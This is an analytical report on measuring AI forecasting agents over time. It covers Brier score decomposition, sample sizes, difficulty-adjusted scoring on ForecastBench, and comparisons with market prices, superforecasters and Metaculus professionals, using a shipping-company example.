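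These breakdowns are less reliable than the total of 15,000 forecasts suggests, because each model's 750 forecasts with search cover only 150 outcomes, 30 of them in politics. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call the comparisons descriptive. The broad pattern over time appears in almost every model, so it is fairly believable, but the figure for one model on one subject could easily be due to chance.

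A breakdown of error by subject may also stop being accurate after a model update. In the study by Li and colleagues, geopolitics was the best category for Claude Opus 4.1, with a score of 0.102, and the worst for the later Opus 4.6, with 0.229, on the same 34 questions. A company should choose a few categories in advance and keep checking them. If it splits its log into forty categories, some will look alarming by chance.

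### A fleet of seven agents, and its "noise"

The longest record of agents in daily use comes from their operators. Vyborov (2026), written with Dmytro Filatov, describes seven agents that have run since February 2026, each covering a subject such as energy, biotech or semiconductors. An eighth agent analyses their errors and sends them advice, and a ninth stores lessons from badly wrong forecasts for them to consult. By July the seven had logged 96,161 forecasts, of which 73,552 had resolved.

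The fleet's Brier score was 0.194. Always forecasting the base rate, known in advance, would have scored 0.217 on the same questions, so the fleet's skill was about 0.105. Five of the seven agents beat their own base rates, one tied, and the seventh did worse, although its raw Brier score was in the middle of the fleet.

The main finding is that 93.5 to 99.7% of the error is "noise", which Vyborov explains as inconsistency. Bias never accounts for more than 6.5%. If this is right, the usual calibration methods address only a few percent of the error.

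The "noise" figure almost certainly includes unavoidable uncertainty about outcomes as well as the agents' inconsistency. If it measured only inconsistency, making the agents consistent would remove at least 93.5% of their error and leave a Brier score of about 0.013, which no forecaster comes close to on questions of this kind.

This is because Vyborov calculated the split over groups of forecasts that share a subject and a time horizon, rather than from repeated runs on the same question. The natural way to do this is to count the average signed error in each group as bias and everything else as noise. Suppose an agent gives 60% to each of 100 ports and 50 of them reopen. The agent is perfectly consistent, and its only fault is a bias of ten points. But the squared bias is 0.01 and the Brier score is 0.26, so the calculation gives 4% bias and 96% noise. It would give 100% noise for a forecaster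 who stated the exact chance every time.

Squaring also makes a substantial bias look negligible. At the fleet's average Brier score, bias's 6.5% share corresponds to a systematic error of 11 percentage points. Correcting it would improve the score by 0.013, more than half of the fleet's 0.023 lead over the base rate, so the finding is no reason to neglect calibration.

The fleet's clearest success was correcting a bias. The analyst told the biotech agent that it was about 11 points underconfident. The agent raised its average confidence by 7.7 points, and its Brier score improved. Three of the five agents that Vyborov compared before and after such feedback improved significantly. The analyst also told the markets and semiconductors agents to be more confident, but they became less confident and did worse on Vyborov's other measure, the "surprise rate".

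A surprise seems to be a forecast that misses the outcome by more than 0.40, the gap that triggers a review. This is a poor measure because it penalises justified uncertainty. If an event has a 55% chance, a forecast of 55% counts as a surprise whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 65% counts as one only 45% of the time, even though its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01. The improvements in Brier score are better evidence, but they come from comparing different months without a control group. The mix of questions may also have changed between those months, which needs a separate adjustment.

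*New Research — A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026), which announces the results, presents the fleet as a system that improves while it runs. The people who wrote it also built the fleet and Trinity, the platform the fleet runs on, so they have an interest in that conclusion. A more serious problem is that the agents write their own questions and resolve their own forecasts. An agent that misreads the news when forecasting may misread it the same way when grading, which weakens Vyborov's claim that reality is a referee nobody can game. Because the record is public, an outsider could resolve a random sample of the forecasts again, which would settle much of the doubt.

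### Measuring inconsistency with repeated runs

To measure real inconsistency, the company has to ask the agent the same question several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between runs on a fixed question from the variation between questions. For a probability forecast, the expected Brier score of a single run has three terms:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² + *v*

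Here *q* is the true chance, *m* is the average forecast the agent would give over very many runs, and *v* is the variance between runs. The first term is unavoidable error, the second is the error the agent makes consistently, and the third is error from inconsistency between runs.

The five runs on the planner's port ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.59 and a variance of about 0.016. If the true chance was 0.7, the unavoidable term is 0.21 and the consistent error is (0.59 − 0.7)², or 0.012. Inconsistency then makes up about 7% of the expected score. Averaging five runs reduces inconsistency from 0.016 to about 0.003 but doesn't change the other two terms.

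Nobody knows *q* for a real port, but the company can estimate *v* on the day of the forecast, before the outcome is known. Five runs on one question give a very rough estimate, so the company should average the variances over many questions. It should also do the runs close together in time, so that changes caused by fresh news aren't counted as inconsistency.

Repeating the whole process, including the search, measures all the inconsistency an operator would experience, while repeating only the reasoning on saved evidence measures how much arises after the search. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a set of 1,417 past questions with a frozen collection of 15 million documents, so every run can search the same material. Vyborov cites a benchmark in which the same model gave a question a probability below 20% in one run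 and above 80% in another, and about 60% of the variation came from the final judgment. Inconsistency is therefore a real problem, even though the fleet's figure doesn't measure it.

Forecasts on different questions, however, should vary when the evidence does. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats information as a component separate from bias and noise. An agent that forecasts 60% for every port has no noise, but only because it ignores its information about each port.

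Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Asking other models helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and concludes that the three behave like one forecaster with some noise. The correlation probably overstates how much their mistakes overlap, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who both knew the exact probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors without making any mistakes.

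### How many questions it takes

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version of the agent is better by 0.02 on the Brier score. That difference would matter, because it is slightly larger than the gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench. Superforecasters led by 0.017 in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

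The company runs both versions on the same questions and subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the number of independent questions it needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² = 784.

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes four times as many questions, or 3,136.

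Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting the same difference takes only 348 questions. They use a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard deviation depends mostly on the gap between the two forecasts. For an event with a 50% chance, it equals that gap, so a standard deviation of 0.2 means the two versions typically disagree by 20 percentage points.

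The company needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. If the versions answered different questions, and each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the company would need 1,568 questions per version. In the *Foresight Arena* simulation, the leading agent's score had a standard error of 0.0099 after about 350 forecasts, but the difference between its score and the market's on the same questions had a standard error of only 0.0036.

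Averaging several runs per question helps further when the agent is inconsistent. In Wang's example, HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, using shared questions and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Those problems have fixed right answers, but chance also affects the outcomes of forecast questions, and rerunning the agent does not reduce that randomness.

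The figure of 784 assumes independent questions, which a shipping company rarely has. Ten questions about one port may all depend on the same dredgers. If the differences within such a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 2,900. At 40 forecasts a week, the company would need nearly 17 months instead of 20 weeks. The same problem affects Vyborov's fleet, where thousands of forecasts may depend on a few movements in the oil price. An analyst can allow for this by treating each port or event, rather than each forecast, as a unit when calculating the margin of error.

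Even a large test can fail to separate agents of similar accuracy. FutureSearch compared nine agents on 1,430 shared questions, and only 22 of the 36 pairs differed significantly in accuracy. FutureSearch notes that a live tournament season has only a few hundred questions. All these sample sizes also apply only if the company tests for a difference once, at the end. If it checks every week and stops when the result looks significant, its false alarm rate will be far above 5%.

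## Comparing scores from different months when the questions change

In June, the shipping company asks its agent 100 questions. Eighty concern routine closures, where the port has a 90% chance of reopening in time, and 20 concern strikes, where the chance is 60%. If the agent states the exact chance every time, its expected Brier score is 0.09 on the routine questions and 0.24 on the strikes, which averages to 0.12. In July, 30 questions concern routine closures and 70 concern strikes. The agent still states the exact chances, but its expected average is now 0.195. A planner who looks only at the monthly average would conclude that the agent had become much worse.

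The simplest correction is to hold the mix of question types constant. If the company always gives the two types equal weight, the agent scores 0.165 in both months. But this works only if the categories capture what made July harder. July's strikes may have been harder to predict than June's, and an average for "strikes" can't show that.

A score can easily depend more on the questions than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven language models the same 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. On questions from ForecastBench, the shares were 77% and 3.2%. The models' shares are very uncertain because there were only seven models, but Murphy also attributed 62% of the variance on ForecastBench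 to the questions.

These shares include luck. If seven models all give a port a 95% chance of reopening and it stays shut, all seven score about 0.90, and the analysis counts the question as very hard. "Difficulty" in this kind of adjustment means how badly forecasters did on a question, even if it looked easy beforehand. This helps when comparing months because the adjustment also removes bad luck that hit every forecaster.

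Another forecaster's score on the same question is one measure of its difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the local crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's own, where the local crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. If the agent scores 0.49 on a question and the crowd scores 0.36, the adjusted score is +0.13. The company can do the same with any reference forecaster that answers every question. It needs another method when different systems have answered different questions and no single reference has answered them all.

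### Separating the forecaster from the questions

The usual method is a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum of three terms:

score = *a* (forecaster) + *d* (question) + *e* (error)

A lower *a* means a better forecaster, and a higher *d* means a harder question. When two forecasters answer the same question, subtracting one score from the other cancels *d* and leaves the difference between their *a* terms, plus error. Fitting the model combines all such comparisons by finding the values of *a* and *d* that minimize the sum of squared errors. At that minimum, each *d* is the average of (score − *a*) over the forecasters who answered the question, and each *a* is the average of (score − *d*) over the questions the forecaster answered.

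Suppose the company runs its old agent from April to June and starts running a new version in May. For simplicity, each month has a single difficulty term and the same number of questions. A real analysis would give each question its own term.

| | April | May | June | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.153 |
| New version | – | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.160 |

The new version scored better than the old one in both months when they ran together, but its raw average is worse because it did not run in April, when the questions were easier.

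To solve the table, we have to fix the zero point, because adding 0.05 to both forecaster terms and subtracting 0.05 from every *d* would fit the scores equally well. We require the two forecaster terms to add up to zero, so the old version's term is *a* and the new version's is −*a*.

- May's difficulty is the average of 0.15 − *a* and 0.12 + *a*, which is 0.135.
- June's difficulty is the average of 0.21 − *a* and 0.20 + *a*, which is 0.205.
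- The new version's term is the average of 0.12 − 0.135 and 0.20 − 0.205, which is −0.01. The old version's term is therefore +0.01.
- April's difficulty is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

The new version scored 0.03 better in May and 0.01 better in June, an average lead of 0.02. To convert this result to ordinary scores, we add the average difficulty of the three months, 0.143, which gives adjusted scores of 0.153 for the old version and 0.133 for the new one.

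Only May and June contributed to this comparison. If the company had replaced the old version with the new one at the end of May, the table could not have shown which was better. The new version's 0.20 in June could come from a good agent in a hard month or a poor agent in an easy one, and the model would fit the data perfectly either way. To compare versions, a company needs to run them side by side for a while.

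Shared questions can also link two systems indirectly. If versions 1 and 2 answered some of the same questions, and so did versions 2 and 3, the gap between versions 1 and 3 is the sum of the two measured gaps. The standard error grows with each link. If each gap is measured on 400 shared questions with a standard error of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.014 across two links and 0.02 across four, which is as large as the difference the company hopes to detect.

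Some well-known comparisons depend on such chains. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters who took part in ForecastBench in July 2024, so comparing them relies on models that came in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that this is extrapolation rather than a head-to-head contest. The Forecasting Research Institute also says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

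### When the forecaster changes too

The model has a single term for each forecaster over the whole period. It therefore assumes that no forecaster gets better or worse, but a company monitoring for drift wants to check whether that is true.

In the table, the new version's lead shrank from 0.03 in May to 0.01 in June. The new version may have become worse, but the model has no term for such a change, so it treats the change as error and gives an average lead of 0.02.

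A decline that affects every system is even harder to see. Suppose both versions use the same search service, and their scores get worse by 0.03 when it loses access to a major news archive in June. The model's difficulty estimate for June's questions rises by 0.03, so the adjusted scores don't change even though the planner is now receiving worse forecasts.

On a benchmark, this error can exaggerate progress. Language models know less about current events as their training data ages. For example, a model might score 0.15 in January and 0.18 in December on equally difficult questions because its knowledge has become stale. If a new model scores 0.15 in December, it only matches the old model's January score. But the fixed-effects model treats the old model's decline as the result of harder questions, so forecasting appears to have improved by 0.03.

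To reduce this problem, ForecastBench excludes models from its difficulty estimates 365 days after their release, according to the code documentation in the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench Stability Analysis*. The code also excludes dummy entrants that always answer 50% or answer at random. Since training ends before release, a model's knowledge may be well over a year old when it reaches the age limit. The limit removes the worst cases, but a model can still deteriorate within its first year, and the estimate doesn't account for that.

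A more complete solution would let each forecaster's term vary over time, with one value for May and another for June. This requires shared questions in every period, because the model can no longer carry a forecaster's ability over from one month to the next. It also requires an anchor, which is at least one forecaster whose term is assumed to stay constant. Without an anchor, adding 0.03 to every forecaster's June term and subtracting 0.03 from the difficulty of every June question leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the model can be used to estimate changes in one system relative to another but not a change common to all of them. A rule such as "forecast the share of similar ports that reopened over the past five years" could serve as the anchor because it doesn't depend on software that could break, although ports themselves may change and make the rule less accurate.

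The analyst can also assume that an agent's ability usually changes slowly, and so use data from neighbouring months when estimating its ability in a given month. This reduces noise but delays the detection of a sudden fault.

Even with an anchor, a time-varying model needs a lot of data. If the two versions share 100 questions a month and their score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, each month's gap has a standard error of 0.02. The change in the gap from May to June has a standard error of 0.028, so a change of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Detecting that change with the same reliability as in the earlier calculation would take 1,568 independent questions in each month, twice the 784 needed to detect a constant gap of the same size.

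### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench is the best-documented attempt to compare forecasters across years. In its original design (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024), the benchmark released 1,000 questions every two weeks about events that hadn't happened yet. Half the questions were combinations of two events. Entrants had 24 hours to answer, which made answering by hand impractical. The benchmark ranked them by raw Brier score, which was fair as long as everyone answered the same questions.

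Raw scores stopped being comparable as new models answered later questions. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. Each round now has 500 questions, half taken from prediction platforms and half generated from datasets. A typical dataset question asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. Each dataset question has up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away.

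The benchmark adjusts scores differently for market and dataset questions. On market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. An entrant who forecast 70% has a Brier score of 0.09, so its adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05. A negative adjusted score means the entrant did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty with the two-way model. Market and dataset results count equally in the overall score, however many questions of each type have resolved.

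The choice of adjustment also affects whether old scores change later. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, compared the published difficulty of 2,987 market questions over five days in August. None changed on the main "tournament" leaderboard, which uses market prices, but all of them changed on a separate leaderboard for models without added tools, which uses the two-way model for market questions too. Every new forecast or outcome alters the two-way model's fit, which can change the scores of systems that stopped forecasting long ago. A company that uses this model should save a dated copy of each month's estimates, because recalculated scores may no longer match its earlier reports.

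Subtracting market prices doesn't change the ranking of systems that answered the same questions, because it lowers every system's average by the same amount. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, proves this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also proves that subtracting the price before fitting a two-way model doesn't affect the adjusted ranking, since the question terms absorb the price. The adjustment therefore changes rankings only by correcting for differences in the questions that systems answered, not by measuring skill more finely.

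The institute tested its method in a simulation, where it could compare each scoring method's ranking of forecasters with the true one. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Two other relative measures fell in between: Metaculus's peer score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same question, at 0.81, and a version of the Brier skill score at 0.78. This is strong evidence for adjusting for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions. But rank correlation measures only the order of forecasters, and a company monitoring a single agent needs to know whether that agent's accuracy has changed.

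New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the tournament leaderboard. The institute based this wait on a comparison of early and complete records. Its published code ranks models on all their forecasts, then on only those from their first few days or weeks, and measures how well the two rankings agree. Dominus reports that on market questions the correlation levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days are also in the top quarter on the full record. The early forecasts are part of the full record, so some of this agreement is automatic.

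The 50-day rule wouldn't suit the shipping company. In 50 days, a ForecastBench entrant answers three or four rounds of 500 questions, although many won't have resolved by then. The company's agent, at 40 forecasts a week, makes fewer than 300 in that time. The company should base its waiting period on the number of resolved, independent questions rather than on a fixed number of days.

Difficulty adjustment also doesn't remove the bias from questions that resolve early. Suppose a port has a 20% chance of reopening, a market's forecast is 20% and the agent's is 30%. If the port reopens early, the agent's adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, which looks excellent. If the deadline passes with the port still shut, the score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05. Over many such ports, the agent scores 0.01 worse than the market on average, but it looks much better until the deadlines pass.

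### A published score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

In March 2026, ForecastBench began publishing its results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Taking the square root converts squared errors back into units of probability, and subtracting from one makes higher scores better. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70.

On a single question, the index gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, a problem that the Forecasting Research Institute first missed and then corrected. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 by saying 70%, but 70 by saying 100%. The incentive nearly disappears when the index is based on the average Brier score of many questions, and with as few as ten independent questions, the best strategy is close to honest reporting. A company that wants to use the index should therefore average the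 Brier scores and then convert the average.

Difficulty adjustment creates another complication. A forecaster who does better than the market has a negative adjusted score, which has no square root. ForecastBench therefore adds a constant, *C*, before the conversion:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

For market questions, according to Dominus, *C* is their average difficulty, which changes as more of them resolve.

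Dominus noticed that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. One question resolved during that period, with only a marginal effect. On the 57 market questions from the July 2024 round that have resolved, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

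| | 9 April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant *C* | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The April value of *C* comes from working backwards from the published index. The August value can be checked independently because the institute publishes the difficulty of every question daily. On 11 August the average for market questions was 0.076935, close to the 0.0768 obtained by working backwards from the leaderboard. Both figures fit the institute's description of market difficulty as the market's Brier score. The superforecasters' index fell because later questions were harder for the market.

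The change in *C* affects the gaps between forecasters' index values as well as the values themselves. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero in both months, but an index of 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The superforecasters' lead over that forecaster shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, although the difference in Brier scores was 0.0173 both times.

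It also hides progress by AI systems. Good Judgment reported in April that the best AI scored 75.8 on market questions. In August, Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, ahead of the superforecasters and an apparent gain of less than one point over April's best AI. Reversing the formula gives adjusted scores of about +0.002 for the April leader and −0.022 for Cassi's system, an improvement of 0.024. With *C* fixed at its April value, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5.

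Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score itself. A company that prefers to show its managers an index can calculate *C* once, from its first few months of questions, and keep it fixed. If it later changes *C* or any other part of the measure, it should recalculate the whole series. ForecastBench's leaderboard file switched from Brier scores to the index on 4 March 2026 without renaming its columns, so a chart drawn directly from the file jumps from about 0.1 to about 70 on that date.

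### Harder questions don't affect all forecasters equally

Subtracting the market's score assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts. For each 1-unit rise in the market's Brier score, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.674.

The difference can make a forecaster's adjusted score improve from one month to the next even though their skill hasn't changed. Suppose the market's average score worsens from 0.06 to 0.10. The average forecaster's raw score would worsen by about 0.027, but the adjustment would subtract an extra 0.040, so the adjusted score would improve by about 0.013.

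Some of this effect comes from luck rather than skill at hard questions. A market might give an event a 95% chance while a more cautious forecaster gives it 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the market's Brier score is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025, an increase of 0.90, and the forecaster's is 0.81 instead of 0.01, an increase of 0.80. The forecaster's score rises less than the market's only because its forecast was more cautious.

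Dominus therefore also grouped the forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market in the group closest to 50%, and the difference between that group and the one farthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest entrants, the difference was 0.013. The superforecasters keep their ranking, because correcting for their mix of questions changes their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. In *TimeSeek*, Claude also did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%.

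If most of a shipping company's questions in June have near-certain answers and most of July's are highly uncertain, a strong agent's adjusted score could appear to improve by as much as 0.013, which would hide over half of a real decline of 0.02. The company can guard against this by calculating the adjusted score separately for questions on which the reference forecast is close to 50% and questions on which it is close to 0% or 100%, although each group will then have fewer questions.

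Item response theory, a method from educational testing, is more flexible. *An IRT forecasting model* adapts it to probability forecasts. The model jointly estimates each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty and each event's "discrimination", or how sharply it separates good forecasters from poor ones. Harder questions can then affect some forecasters more than others. But estimating two properties for every question requires many forecasters per question, and a company with two versions of one agent has too few.

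## Markets, human experts and older versions as yardsticks

Every difficulty adjustment compares the agent with another forecaster, so the result depends on the choice of forecaster. The shipping company could use a market price, a panel of people, an older version of its agent or a simple rule. It could also test the agent in a simulated world, where the company can measure the true probabilities. Most published comparisons use markets and panels, which rarely cover a question as narrow as whether one port will reopen.

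### Market prices

A market price is free to look up, reflects much of the news that the agent can read, and is a fairly good forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

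Market prices adjust to news, but their accuracy can change. If more traders start using good agents, prices will probably become more accurate, and an agent whose ability hasn't changed will seem to get worse by comparison.

Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench did better than the market. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average lead or deficit against the market could vary by chance. Of the entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

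The correction matters because two entries beat the market on an ordinary significance test: Cassi AI's system, by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median forecast, by 0.017. But 90 entries scored close enough to the market that they might be no better or worse than it. If so, each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better through luck, and we would expect about two to do so.

Dominus still takes the two results seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is a good reason to take the superforecasters' result seriously, because they have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is a weaker reason in Cassi AI's case, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system in July for doing well on largely the same questions. The 442 losing entries include plain language models without search tools, so their number isn't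 evidence against the best agents.

### What copying the price earns

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from the day the organisers put the question set together, ten days before forecasts are due. It scores entrants against the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. On the 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the price entrants saw.

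Dominus summarizes the main result as 442 entries doing worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses a later, better price. Fewer entries would probably fall short of the shown price. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries score no higher than the later price, and 204 no higher than the shown price. The institute told Dominus that the later price is the right reference because tournament entrants have tools, which could include a way to look up current prices.

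The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026, on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the shown price | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

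The two rows for the baseline models come from an experiment in which ForecastBench ran each model twice on the same questions, once without the market price and once with it. The models did hardly better without the price than if they had answered 50% every time. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, but the models would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged.

An agent's good results on market questions may therefore come largely from the market price, which the planner doesn't have for the port. The baseline models also lacked a full agent's tools, so removing the price should hurt an agent that searches well less than it hurt them.

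Copying the market price can also hide drift. An agent that does this will score about the same as the market even if its own reasoning has become much worse, and the company would discover the problem only on questions without a market.

Some models clearly copy market prices. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. One anonymous system in the leaderboard's top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. But half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters could easily agree that closely. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

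The company can measure its agent's dependence on prices by running it twice on public questions, once with market websites blocked. The company should also log the market price at the minute of each forecast, since comparing the forecast with a later price would make the agent look worse than it was.

Good Judgment recounts a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who put a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one success at that probability is weak evidence that they forecast better than the market. If the market is at 92%, a forecaster who says 100% has a Brier score 0.0064 better than the market's when the event happens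 and 0.154 worse when it doesn't, so one failure would cancel the gains from 24 successes.

### A human panel that forecast once

ForecastBench compares agents with 39 superforecasters who answered its questions once, in July 2024. Their forecasts are a fixed standard, and the institute had to pay for them only once. But today's agents have answered different questions, so every comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The superforecasters' overall score also rests on less data than it appears to, because half of it comes from the 57 market questions that have resolved.

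The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of likely parity on tests of whether each leading system differed from this panel. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to show a difference, but that doesn't show that the systems and the panel forecast equally well.

The margins of error on market questions are wide. Cassi AI's lead over the market was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters' lead. Combining the uncertainty that Dominus gives for each lead produces a 95% interval for this difference of about −0.020 to +0.029, so the system could be either worse or better than the superforecasters. The institute itself acknowledges the large overlap between the intervals, and reads its results as a sign that the best systems have drawn level with the superforecasters, not that they have passed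 them.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It says about eight people answered each question, compared with 16 or more in even a basic commercial order. It adds that the dataset questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024, but AI developers have since been able to study the templates and sources. The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its points still limit what parity means here. AI systems have roughly matched the median of people who forecast once, which is easier than matching a team that discusses and revises its forecasts.

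A reader of the report by Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair because crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. This objection applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

Early results on a benchmark can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. According to Good Judgment, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by mid-April as more questions resolved. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. That result is harder to attribute to luck, although all 17 were compared with the same small set of human forecasts.

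The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had just spoken to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence of parity.

### Professionals who forecast every season

Metaculus avoids the problem of an ageing panel by having ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. In early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, it drew about 100 questions at random from those it was about to give the bots. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

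Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses each team's probability that it wouldn't. Suppose the bots give the port a 60% chance of reopening and the Pros give it 70%. The bots score −15.4 if it reopens and +28.8 if it stays shut. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

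| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, in relative terms. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.25%.

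The bots improved unevenly. The first four intervals overlap so much that, as Metaculus notes, the bots' true level might have been −15 throughout. The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be chance, but the further one-point change by summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784, according to Wilson).

The series shows how good the best available bots are rather than tracking any particular system, so a company's own agent could get worse while the series improves. Each season, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, and developers may change their bots during the season. The number of bots has also grown, from 96 in Q2 2025 to 274 in summer 2026.

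The bots' score also depends on how many of them Metaculus combines. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. A company that runs one agent will probably trail the Pros by more than the headline figure.

A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its own analyses, reports that one of its bots came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, ahead of 97% of them. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, ahead of fewer than half of that group.

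A panel of forecasters is the only human yardstick that can cover a company's private questions. Suppose the company pays a few experienced forecasters to answer 20 of its questions each month, randomly chosen, without seeing the agent's forecasts. If the difference between the panel's and the agent's Brier scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.2, a year of answers can reliably detect an average gap of about 0.036. That would be enough to show whether the agent is far behind people who know shipping, but too imprecise to reveal gradual drift.

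### An older version run in parallel

An older version of the agent can answer every private question on the same day as the current one. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 per question. At that price, the 784 shared questions needed to detect a difference of 0.02 would cost about $6,300. An older version is therefore much cheaper than a panel and can be used on far more questions.

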